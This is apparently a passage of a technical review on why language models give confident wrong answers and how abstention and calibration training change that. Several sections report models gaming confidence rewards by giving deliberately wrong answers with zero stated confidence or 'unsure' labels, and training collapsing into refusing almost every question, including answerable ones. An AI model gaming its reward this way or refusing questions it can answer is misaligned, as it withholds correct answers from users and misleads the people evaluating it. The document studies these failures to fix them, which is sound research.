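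A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the question and answer, trained a probe on its activations, and took a weighted average of that probe's score and the score from a probe on the answering model. This leaves the answering model unchanged and requires only one pass through the second model.

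Much of the improvement may come from using a larger model as the reader. Qwen2.5-7B's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on its answers to the science questions. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model as the reader raised this to between 0.836 and 0.845, while adding Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the reader, the best combination gave the original model's probe zero weight. A developer who can run such a large model on every answer should also consider having it answer the questions.

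### Errors on questions the model can answer

*HACK* (2025) sorts errors by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and whether it is certain of its answer. In the first section's hydrochloric acid example, the model had the relevant knowledge but was certain of the wrong answer it gave after some chatty lines about a school project.

Simhi and colleagues collected such errors with the school-project prompt and a second prompt about two students taking a test. Depending on the model and the measure of certainty, 10% to 40% of the errors scored above the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Instruction tuning made the problem worse. With the school-project prompt, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

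The same confident errors also recurred across the two prompts more often than chance would predict. For Llama on trivia questions, 27% of the questions with a confident error under either prompt had one under both, compared with 3.6% for random sets of errors of the same size. A larger model didn't solve the problem, since Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its errors as Gemma-2-9B, or slightly more so.

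These shares cover only errors on known questions after a distracting prompt, so they don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use. The prompt about the students also includes an instruction that guessing is better than not answering, much like the grading that Kalai and colleagues criticize. The school-project prompt has no such instruction but still produced confident errors.

Asking the question again in plain words should expose many of these errors, because the researchers included only questions that the model had answered correctly when they were worded plainly. The overlap between the two prompts suggests that the second wording has to be plain, not just different.

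### More confident errors after post-training

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how training affects confident errors. It compared five base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and give responses that people prefer. The test had 22,267 questions, 12,509 from PopQA and 9,758 trivia questions. An answer's confidence score was the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and a wrong answer scoring at least 0.95 counted as a confident error. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

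| Model | Confident errors, base → post-trained | Share of questions with a score of 0.95 or more | Error rate among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 11.1% → 24.7% | 3.9% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 8.7% → 31.0% | 2.6% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 6.5% → 25.1% | 2.6% → 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 7.8% → 23.9% | 3.2% → 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 13.0% → 39.5% | 3.7% → 23.5% |

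The number of confident errors rose 10- to 35-fold after post-training, partly because post-training raised confidence scores overall. A fixed cut-off of 0.95 accepts two to four times as many answers after post-training, including more correct ones. For Mistral-7B, 97 of 2,475 accepted answers were wrong before post-training and 1,366 of 5,499 were wrong after, so the error count rose 14-fold but the error rate rose about sixfold. These two rates are also measured at different coverages (the share of questions answered), and the post-trained model could use a stricter threshold.

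Other figures in the paper allow a rough comparison at matched coverage. Among the post-trained Mistral's answers above 0.95, 22.3% of the most confident 80% were wrong, and 20.9% of the most confident 70%, so about 32% of the answers between those two cutoffs were wrong. If error rates don't rise with confidence beyond that point, at least 14% of the model's 2,475 most confident answers were wrong, compared with 3.9% for the base model. Post-training thus raised the error rate among the most confident answers, though perhaps by a factor of four rather than 14.

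Two of the paper's tables show a large increase in confident errors after post-training, but the exact figures are uncertain because the tables conflict. In the other table, Mistral-7B's confident errors rise from 63 to 1,630, and its error rate above the cut-off rises from 1.1% to 15.4%. Post-training lowers the model's overall accuracy from 52.3% to 41.6% in the first table but raises it from about 36% to 48% in the other.

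Huang and colleagues' own test doesn't support their claim that the changed weights cause most of the increase in confident errors. They ran the post-trained models both in their usual chat format and with a bare question-and-answer prompt. Mistral made 1,630 confident errors in the chat format and 864 with the bare prompt, compared with 63 for the base model. The changed weights alone therefore account for about half of the increase with Mistral, a third with Qwen3-8B and 15% with Llama-3-8B. A developer can change the prompt format without retraining, but Huang and colleagues don't report how accurate the answers were with the bare prompt.

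The researchers also followed Tülu 3, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with published weights for each training stage. The base model made 63 confident errors. The number rose to 258 after supervised fine-tuning and 621 after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favor the better one. It reached 852 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Over the same stages, the error rate among answers with confidence above 0.95 rose from 4% to 8%, 12% and 13%. The rise in the last stage fits the argument that rewarding accuracy concentrates probability on one answer, but the two earlier stages together added more errors.

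To see where the confidence arises, Huang and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into next-token scores (logits). For confident errors, the gap between the top two logits stayed near zero until about the last 15% of the layers, then grew to more than 4, which makes the top token over 50 times as likely as the second. The gap grew the same way for confident right answers, so it can't be used to tell the two apart.

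The first token of the right answer was among the model's top five predictions for about half of the confident errors on trivia. On PopQA's more obscure facts, that token's median rank was 42 for Mistral and 16 for Qwen. Some confident errors may therefore involve facts that the model has partly learned, while others probably reflect missing knowledge.

### How many of these errors can a filter remove?

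When Huang and colleagues resampled Mistral's confident errors ten times, the model repeated the same wrong answer 68.4% of the time and gave the right answer only 7.1% of the time. They report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for post-trained ones. They don't make clear whether both AUROCs come from the same range of confidence, which could affect the comparison a lot.

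Their appendix compares several scores on 500 right and 500 wrong answers per model, all with a confidence of at least 0.95. This comparison measures what a second filter can add after a strict first one.

| Score | AUROC, Mistral-7B | AUROC, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| Gap between the top two logits | 0.609 | 0.697 |
| Answer probability | 0.661 | 0.723 |
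| Entropy of the final token probabilities | 0.686 | 0.732 |

The results for agreement are doubtful because the same table reports an AUROC near 0.5 and near-perfect results on two other measures, which cannot both be right. The other scores did better than guessing, but not by enough to make a good filter. When 80% of these high-confidence answers were kept, the best score raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen. A perfect score would have raised it above 92% for both.

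The researchers also tried five defenses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One of them, DoLa, subtracts an earlier layer's logits from the final layer's and can change the answer. They counted a defense as usable only if it kept at least 97% of the confident right answers.

| Defense | Confident errors removed | Confident right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to admit uncertainty | 5.6% | 65.2% |
| Asking the model to check its answer | 4.9% | 81.4% |
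| Agreement among ten samples | 6.8% | 97.4% |
| DoLa | 8.3% | 97.1% |
| Entropy threshold | 4.8% | 97.0% |

The first row appears to mix results from two models. In the appendix, the prompt that kept 65.2% of right answers was for Qwen3-8B, and it removed 74.8% of the confident errors, not 5.6%.

The limit of 8.3% also depends on the 97% requirement. A looser entropy threshold removed 42% of Mistral's confident errors and 16.5% of its confident right answers. At those rates, it would remove about 574 errors and 682 right answers from the 5,499 answers in the main comparison. Under Chow's scoring, the trade is worthwhile if the penalty for an error is more than 1.2 times the reward for a right answer. A medical service might accept that trade, but about 19% of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

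A probe might do better. Huang and colleagues didn't include probes among the five defenses, but they did train some to separate confident right answers from confident errors. Probes on the middle and late layers had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.82. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.80 would remove about a quarter of the errors while keeping 97% of the right answers.

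Supplying the missing information worked better still. When Mistral received a passage or database entry with the evidence for the right answer, about 68% of its confident errors became right answers and the other 32% stayed wrong. Subtracting the effect of the new prompt format lowers the 68% to 57%. This is a best case, because a real system would have to find the right evidence itself, but the improvement is far above the 8.3% limit and required no change to the model's weights.

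### Limiting confidence during training

Huang and colleagues propose a change to DPO as a remedy. For each pair of responses, ordinary DPO minimizes

$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

where m measures how much more strongly the model favors the better response than it did before training. The loss keeps falling as m grows, so training never stops pushing the two responses apart, even when the model knows nothing about the subject. The new method stops rewarding increases in m above a cap:

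$$M = 3.8\,e^{-H/\ln K}$$

H is the entropy of the original model's probabilities for the first token, and K is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The cap is 3.8 if the original model assigned all its probability to one token and about 1.4 if it assigned every token the same probability. Once m passes the cap, that pair no longer changes the weights.

The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 pairs for up to ten epochs (passes through the data). The model made 1,615 confident errors before this training.

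| Epochs | Confident errors, ordinary DPO | Confident errors, capped DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 |
| 5 | 2,045 | 1,610 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 |

The paper's headline 35.3% reduction in confident errors compares capped DPO with ordinary DPO after eight epochs, when ordinary DPO had made the model much worse. After one epoch, the difference was only 2.4%. Compared with the model before training, capped DPO reduced confident errors by 3.5% after eight epochs and 8.4% after ten. It left overall accuracy almost unchanged (47.8% before, 47.6% after), while ordinary DPO lowered it to 42.9%. Capped DPO slightly worsened ECE, from 0.357 to 0.363.

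The cap thus mainly prevents the damage from repeated training, much of which a developer could also avoid by stopping after one epoch. The 8.4% reduction is about what the best of the five defenses achieved on Llama while keeping 97% of right answers. The study is therefore better evidence that filters relying on the model's own output can catch only a limited share of confident errors than that retraining greatly reduces them. It also doesn't report how many right answers scored above 0.95 after ten epochs, so the error rate among confident answers may have fallen by more or less than 8.4%.

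Capped training may help more by making errors easier to detect. For answers with confidence above 0.95, the AUROC of final-token entropy was 0.781 after capped DPO, compared with 0.615 after ordinary DPO and 0.686 before either kind of training. The AUROC of agreement between samples was also higher after capped DPO, at 0.658 compared with 0.508 after ordinary DPO. But a probe on the late layers reached about 0.80 even after ten epochs of ordinary DPO, so a developer with access to the model's activations could detect errors about as well without the cap.

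## What happens when a model is trained to say "I don't know"?

Abstention training can remove more than half of a model's wrong answers on questions like those in training. But the model may also learn to decline questions it could have answered, especially on new subjects, and in some experiments it stopped answering almost entirely.

### Labels for known and unknown questions

R-Tuning sorts training questions into known and unknown, then teaches the model to decline the unknown ones, so the definition of "known" matters a lot. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a version of R-Tuning as a baseline. It sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the question's label to "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong. A question that the model gets right just 1% of the time has a 92% chance of being labeled known, so the model would usually learn to answer it. Under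 Chow's rule, answering at 1% confidence makes sense only if the penalty for an error is at most about a hundredth of the reward for a right answer. The labels also stay fixed during training, although training can change which questions the model gets right.

### Rewarding abstention

TruthRL gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. These rewards match Chow's scoring with L = 1, so the model should answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

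TruthRL uses the GRPO algorithm. Suppose the model samples four responses, of which one is right, one is an abstention and two are wrong. The average reward is −0.25, so the abstention gets an advantage of +0.30 and becomes more likely. With two right answers, one abstention and one wrong answer, the average is +0.25 and the abstention gets −0.30. Abstaining thus becomes more likely when wrong answers outnumber right ones, as the 50% threshold requires. (Wei and colleagues describe every group that contains a right answer as discouraging abstention, but the first example is an exception.)

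If abstentions instead earned −1, the same as errors, the model would learn nothing from a group with only abstentions and wrong answers. Training on groups with a right answer would make it less likely to abstain. In the experiments, this two-valued reward nearly eliminated abstention.

The training questions came from CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages as possible evidence. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG test questions, with selective risk calculated from the published rates. The model declined to answer the remaining questions.

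| Training | Right / wrong, no web pages | Selective risk | Right / wrong, with web pages | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% / 44.5% | 52.6% | 48.8% / 43.5% | 47.1% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 28.9% / 71.1% | 71.1% | 50.7% / 49.3% | 49.3% |
| R-Tuning | 25.8% / 39.5% | 60.5% | 48.4% / 33.1% | 40.6% |
| Two-valued reward | 42.8% / 57.2% | 57.2% | 60.3% / 39.5% | 39.6% |
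| TruthRL | 38.7% / 16.3% | 29.6% | 56.6% / 19.4% | 25.5% |

TruthRL cut wrong answers by 63% without web pages and by 55% with them. With web pages, it also gave more right answers than the original model, so abstention alone doesn't explain the improvement. The two-valued reward produced the most right answers but also about two to three and a half times as many errors as TruthRL. Wei and colleagues report that TruthRL made the model's outputs even more confident, but a smaller share of the high-confidence outputs were wrong.

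Without web pages, R-Tuning made the model decline 35% of questions, yet its selective risk (the share of the answers it gave that were wrong) was higher than before training. The fine-tuning itself seems to have damaged the answers, since fine-tuning on correct answers alone lowered accuracy from 40% to 29%. R-Tuning worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, where selective risk fell from 73% to 54%, averaged over four datasets without retrieval. But the share of questions answered correctly also fell, from 22.7% to 9.8%. With TruthRL, selective risk was 41% and the model answered 18.6% of questions correctly.

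The methods differed most on GSM8K, a set of school math problems unlike the training questions. The original Llama model solved 83.0% of them. After R-Tuning, it declined to answer 91.3% and solved 2.4%. After TruthRL, it declined to answer 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

Changing the reward for abstaining changes the threshold the model learns for answering. If the reward is b, the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds (1 + b)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of b on CRAG with web pages.

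| Reward for abstaining | Ideal threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 84.6% | 31.8% |
| 0 | 50% | 76.0% | 25.5% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 66.3% | 23.8% |

The paper concludes that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best. But its main measure, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, is the same scoring used to train that model. If each abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would win by 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how harmful an error is in use, and changing it requires another training run, while a filter needs only a new threshold.

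### Learning from agreement between answers

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, judge each sampled answer separately instead of labeling the whole question. The model gives an answer and adds "sure" or "unsure", which counts as an abstention. During training, the model samples ten answers and a second model groups them by meaning. "Sure" earns a reward if the answer's group has at least five members, and "unsure" earns one if the group is smaller. In the earlier birthplace example, where six answers name Vienna, three Graz and one Linz, the model should say "sure" with Vienna and "unsure" with the others.

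The model also gets a reward for right answers. Without this reward, the model declined almost every question, because it could earn the confidence reward by giving unusual wrong answers and marking them "unsure".

An and Xu trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank factual questions, and tested it on three other datasets too. Their reliability score, from 0 to 100, combines how well the trained model still answers questions the original model got right with how well it declines those the original model got wrong.

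| Method | Pararel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning with semantic entropy | 76.6 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with semantic entropy | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| Semantic confidence reward | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

R-Tuning had the best score on Pararel but did much worse elsewhere. On TriviaQA, it cut the share of questions answered correctly from 68.4% to 26.3%, while the new method reduced it only to 61.7%. The two semantic-entropy methods used the same training data, so the difference between them suggests that reinforcement learning itself helps a great deal on new datasets. On TriviaQA, reinforcement learning accounts for 17 of the 23 points between the second row and the last.

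The new reward handles self-consistent errors poorly, because the model repeats them in nearly every sample. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, the model gets the confidence reward for saying "sure". The reward for right answers doesn't help either, since all ten samples miss it and GRPO learns only from differences in reward between samples.

### How ordinary training changes abstention

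Most post-training doesn't aim at abstention but can still affect it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. Some have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others leave out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it. The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained, asked for clarification or expressed uncertainty. An automatic judge, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time, classified the responses. Larger models were hardly better. For example, Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights had nearly the same average recall.

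The researchers also tested Tülu 3 at different stages of its training. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO raised recall on most kinds of questions, but recall on questions with missing context fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, possibly because the training data contained few such questions. Recall then fell in the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Huang and colleagues found that all three stages increased Tülu 3's confident errors. The two results are compatible because the questions in Huang's study had known answers. A model can get better at recognizing questions that have no answer while becoming more certain of its wrong answers to questions that do.

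Training for step-by-step reasoning reduced recall by an average of 24% in two models, compared with the chat models they were built from. Recall fell even on math and science questions, where accuracy improved. Letting one of the reasoning models, s1.1, reason at greater length raised its accuracy further, but its recall stayed level on one math dataset and fell on another. The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall for both reasoning and chat models without making them much more likely to decline answerable questions.

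### How a model can stop answering altogether

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how a model rewarded for abstaining can learn to decline questions it would almost always get right.

Consider one question that the model answers with probability a and declines otherwise. Training adjusts a number v that controls this choice, like a gate:

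$$a=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

If the answer has a chance q of being right and an error costs L points, answering earns m = q − (1 − q)L on average. The expected reward is therefore am. A small increase in v raises a at the rate a(1 − a), so it changes the expected reward at the rate

$$a(1-a)\,m$$

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the original model answered with probability a₀, the divergence for this gate is

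$$a\ln\frac{a}{a_0}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-a_0}$$

Its slope with respect to a is v − v₀, where v₀ is the original value of v. Its slope with respect to v is therefore a(1 − a)(v − v₀). With a penalty of strength β, the total push on v is

$$a(1-a)\left[m-\beta(v-v_0)\right]$$

The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both terms. As the model stops answering, a approaches zero, and the reward for answering and the pull back toward the original model fade together. Suppose L is 4.5 and the model is right 95% of the time, so answering earns 0.725 points on average. The reward pushes v up with a strength of 0.065 when the model answers 90% of the time, but only 0.00007 when it answers once in 10,000 tries. (Reversing the two models in the KL divergence would avoid this problem, but the usual penalty doesn't do that.)

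A weak push alone wouldn't close the gate, since it still points the right way. If every question had its own gate and β were small, each gate would settle on the decision that Chow's rule recommends. In the systems that Che and colleagues analyze, collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question would lose points on average, which happens when average accuracy is below L/(1 + L).
- The gates for different questions depend on a shared signal with a limited range, so pressure to decline hard questions also affects easy ones.
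- Abstaining is a separate action that the model can choose during training.

For example, suppose 80% of the questions are hard, with a 25% chance that the model is right, and the rest are easy, with a 95% chance. With L = 4.5, answering a hard question loses 3.125 points on average and answering an easy one gains 0.725. If one gate controls all the questions, the hard ones push it down with a weight of 0.8 × 3.125 = 2.5 and the easy ones push it up with a weight of 0.2 × 0.725 = 0.145, so the model learns to decline everything.

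Training can look successful as the model stops answering, because the average reward rises toward zero from about −2.36, its value when the model answers everything. The best policy, answering only the easy questions, would earn 0.145. The gate can eventually learn to tell the easy questions apart, but the signals for doing so have become so weak that this may take far longer than a normal training run.

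### How GRPO can erase the error penalty

GRPO adds a second problem when answers become rare. Suppose a group of G samples contains one answer with reward r, and the rest are abstentions with reward 0. The mean is r/G and the standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G. The answer's advantage is therefore

$$\frac{r-r/G}{|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G}=\pm\sqrt{G-1}$$

The sign is positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one, and the size of r cancels out. In a group of eight, a right answer gets +2.65 and a wrong one −2.65, whether the developer set the error penalty at 4.5 or 100. The average advantage of an answer is

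$$(2q-1)\sqrt{G-1}$$

which is positive when q is above 1/2. GRPO thus turns any error penalty into a penalty of 1 and moves the learned threshold from L/(1 + L) to 1/2. At L = 4.5 the threshold should be 82%. An answer with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.65 points on average, but GRPO still makes it more likely.

This happens only when the model answers a question less than about once per group. When it answers more often, the intended penalty again determines whether answering becomes more or less likely. For questions with a chance of success between 50% and 82%, the two effects can balance at roughly one answer per group, and how often the model answers then depends on the size of the group rather than the harm of an error.

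If a model answers 0.1% of the time and its responses are sampled in groups of eight, 99.2% of groups contain only abstentions and provide no training signal. Discarding these groups and sampling more doesn't solve the problem, because the expected progress per sample stays the same.

### Tests of the collapse

Che and colleagues tested their theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with trivia questions. The model was right about 15% to 35% of the time on 80% of the training questions and at least 90% of the time on the rest. Its first token had to be either one that meant "answer" or one that meant "refuse". The training algorithm didn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, so that normalization couldn't have caused a collapse.

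The researchers then measured how likely the model was to answer 500 new questions that it usually got right. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.008 within ten training steps, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

In a control experiment, the hard questions no longer contributed to the reward signal, but everything else, including the KL penalty, stayed the same. The median remained at 1.000 in all three runs, which is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the model to decline the easy ones. After the collapse, the reward signal measured zero and the KL signal measured below 0.0000000002, compared with a reward signal of 108 in the control.

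In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter version, the median probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps. This model had started out more cautious, and when given the option to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. The median stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then recovered to 1.0 between steps 6,300 and 7,900, but the average reached only 0.65. In the control, the median rose to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.0.

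The experiments show that collapse can happen, but not how common it is in practice. Che and colleagues designed the mix of questions to meet the conditions, used models from one family and reduced abstention to a choice between two tokens. They didn't test models that decline to answer in their own words.

### Training confidence instead of abstention

The proposed repair is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its reward is

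$$\alpha Y+1-(Y-c)^2$$

Raising the reported confidence c changes the expected reward at the rate 2(q − c), where q is the true chance of being right, so training pushes c toward q. This push does not vanish as confidence falls. After training, the developer withholds answers whose confidence is below L/(1 + L), so the system still uses post-hoc abstention.

The weight α on right answers has to be greater than 1. Without that term, a model with perfectly calibrated confidence would score 1 − q(1 − q), which is 0.76 for a 40% chance of being right but 1 for an answer that is certain to be wrong. The model could therefore gain by making its answers worse and reporting zero confidence. With α = 2, which the researchers used, the scores are 1.56 and 1. (RLCR's reward is of the same kind, with a weight of 1.)

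On a similar mix of questions, this training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. Some of the accuracy gain may come from learning the answers to the training questions. A small linear layer, much like a probe, produced the confidence estimates from the model's internal state, so the results don't show that a model can learn to state reliable confidence estimates in words.

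### Why TruthRL didn't collapse

Che and colleagues give two reasons why TruthRL reduced errors without making the model refuse everything. TruthRL already uses an error penalty of 1, so replacing the penalty with 1 changes nothing. Its training questions also came with retrieved evidence, which may have raised accuracy to at least 50%, the point where answering every question stops losing points on average with that penalty. They add that a rising reward doesn't rule out a collapse into refusing everything, since the reward also rises during one.

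The results for Llama with web pages fit the second reason, since the model trained with the two-valued reward got 60.3% of the questions right. The results without web pages fit less well, because Qwen got only 35.3% right with that reward, yet the TruthRL model still answered about a third of the questions. If the TruthRL model also trained without web pages, something else must have prevented the collapse. Its decisions to answer different questions may not have been linked closely enough.

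One TruthRL run did end in near-total abstention. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers during training with a simple rule-based grader, the trained model declined about 96% of the questions, and almost none of its answers were right. A rule-based grader can mark right answers as wrong because of their wording. If it does so often enough, abstaining earns more reward than answering, even when the model knows the answer. The run is consistent with the collapse theory, but grading errors could also explain it.

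### How often deployed models guess

The earlier SimpleQA results for GPT-5 mini and o4-mini showed how much abstention can differ between deployed models with similar accuracy. Kalai and colleagues also published figures for gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini on the same test. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
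| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 76% |

At 48% coverage, a perfect filter on o4-mini's answers would keep all the correct ones and have a selective risk of 50%, while a useless filter would leave the risk at 76%. The newer model's 54% is close to the best any filter could have achieved with those answers.

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a different measure. Its test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 questions in six fields and penalizes wrong answers. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses when it doesn't give the right answer:

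$$\text{guessing rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{declined}}$$

The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

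These rates differ from selective risk, which is the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 24 wrong, and declines 16. Its guessing rate is 60% and its selective risk is 29%. Another model gets 10 right and 9 wrong, and declines 81. Its guessing rate is 10%, but its selective risk is 47%.

Real models show the same difference. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort with an accuracy of 67%, the highest on the test, and an overall score of 43. If that score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model got about 24% wrong and declined 9%. Its guessing rate would then have been about 73%, even though only about 26% of the answers it gave were wrong. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights, has the lowest guessing rate on the same list, at 1%. It probably declines nearly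 everything it can't answer.

Developers also use the term "hallucination rate" for their own measures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2% within hours. Readers can't compare such figures with Artificial Analysis's rates without knowing which questions and denominator OpenAI used.

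None of these comparisons isolates the effect of abstention training. The models differ in size, knowledge, reasoning effort and many other parts of their training. When a model knows more, the questions it might guess on are also harder. To measure the effect of abstention training, a developer would need to test the same model with and without it on the same questions, and also compare the trained version with the original plus a filter, with both answering the same share of questions.

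## Does training a model's stated confidence work better than scoring its answers afterwards?

When a model is trained to state its confidence, a threshold outside the model still determines when to abstain. The trained model's stated confidence is far more useful than that of a model without this training. But scores computed after the model answers, such as agreement between several sampled answers, have sometimes worked as well or better.

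### Rewarding honest confidence

A scoring rule sets a penalty for a stated confidence q once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if the model gets its lowest expected penalty by stating its true chance of being right, p. One proper rule is the squared error, or Brier score, with an expected value of

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$$

If p is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 when the model states 0.7, 0.25 when it states 0.5 and 0.30 when it states 1. Without the squares, the rule would be improper. The expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1, so the model could lower its expected penalty by overstating its confidence.

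Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use this rule in RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With Y again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$Y-(q-Y)^2$$

When the model states its true chance p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model earns the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately.

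Log loss, which is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, is also proper. But subtracting it instead of the squared error can make a deliberately wrong answer the best choice. The table shows the expected reward under each rule.

| What the model does | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an answer with a 60% chance, states 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| Gives the same answer, states 90% | 0.27 | −0.38 |
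| Gives an answer with a 20% chance, states 20% | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| Gives a wrong answer on purpose, states 0% | 0 | 0 |

With log loss, a deliberately wrong answer scores better than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Giving correctness more weight lowers this threshold, but never to zero. With a weight of 5, it is still about 2%.

For the squared error, a weight of 1 is just enough, but the incentive is weak on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from zero to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward. With the weight of 2 that Che and colleagues used, the same improvement would add 0.11.

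Damani and colleagues compared training with log loss and with squared error on a toy task in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. The prompt let the model give an invalid answer with zero confidence. After training with log loss, it did this on nearly every question, so it had perfect calibration and zero accuracy. After training with squared error, it got 34.4% right, with an ECE of 0.02.

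On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the log-loss version didn't collapse, possibly because the prompt there didn't offer a ready-made wrong answer. It got 59.5% right, against 62.1% for RLCR. The model trained on squared error alone did collapse, giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

### RLCR compared with scores added to an ordinary model

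For the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, two-thirds of which lacked at least one of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The RLCR model reasons, answers, describes what might be wrong and then states its confidence. The comparison model learned by RLVR, which rewards only right answers. The researchers scored its answers in several ways:

- Two classifiers, each a second 7-billion-parameter model, learned from graded answers to predict correctness. One used log loss and the other the squared error.
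- A linear probe read the RLVR model's last layer.
- The answer probability was the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

They then repeated the experiment with 15,000 math problems. Each cell in the table gives AUROC, then ECE. The "Other" columns average over datasets from outside the training domain.

| Score | HotpotQA | Other, after HotpotQA | Math | Other, after math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
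| RLVR, stated confidence | 0.50 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.26 | 0.52 / 0.49 |
| RLVR, answer probability | 0.72 / 0.36 | 0.60 / 0.42 | 0.52 / 0.26 | 0.52 / 0.43 |
| RLVR, probe | 0.55 / 0.10 | 0.53 / 0.38 | 0.65 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.30 |
| RLVR, log-loss classifier | 0.66 / 0.07 | 0.58 / 0.24 | 0.78 / 0.10 | 0.55 / 0.33 |
| RLVR, squared-error classifier | 0.65 / 0.09 | 0.60 / 0.33 | 0.78 / 0.10 | 0.57 / 0.27 |
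| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 / 0.03 | 0.68 / 0.21 | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.25 |
| RLCR with warm-up | – | – | 0.78 / 0.08 | 0.66 / 0.18 |

On HotpotQA, the plain answer probability ranked answers best, although its lead over RLCR is within the margin of error (about 0.04 for each figure). It was very poorly calibrated, but rescaling it on some labeled answers could fix that, and filtering doesn't require good calibration. RLCR's clear advantage on this dataset was good calibration without rescaling. Accuracy was nearly the same, 62.1% for RLCR and 63.0% for RLVR.

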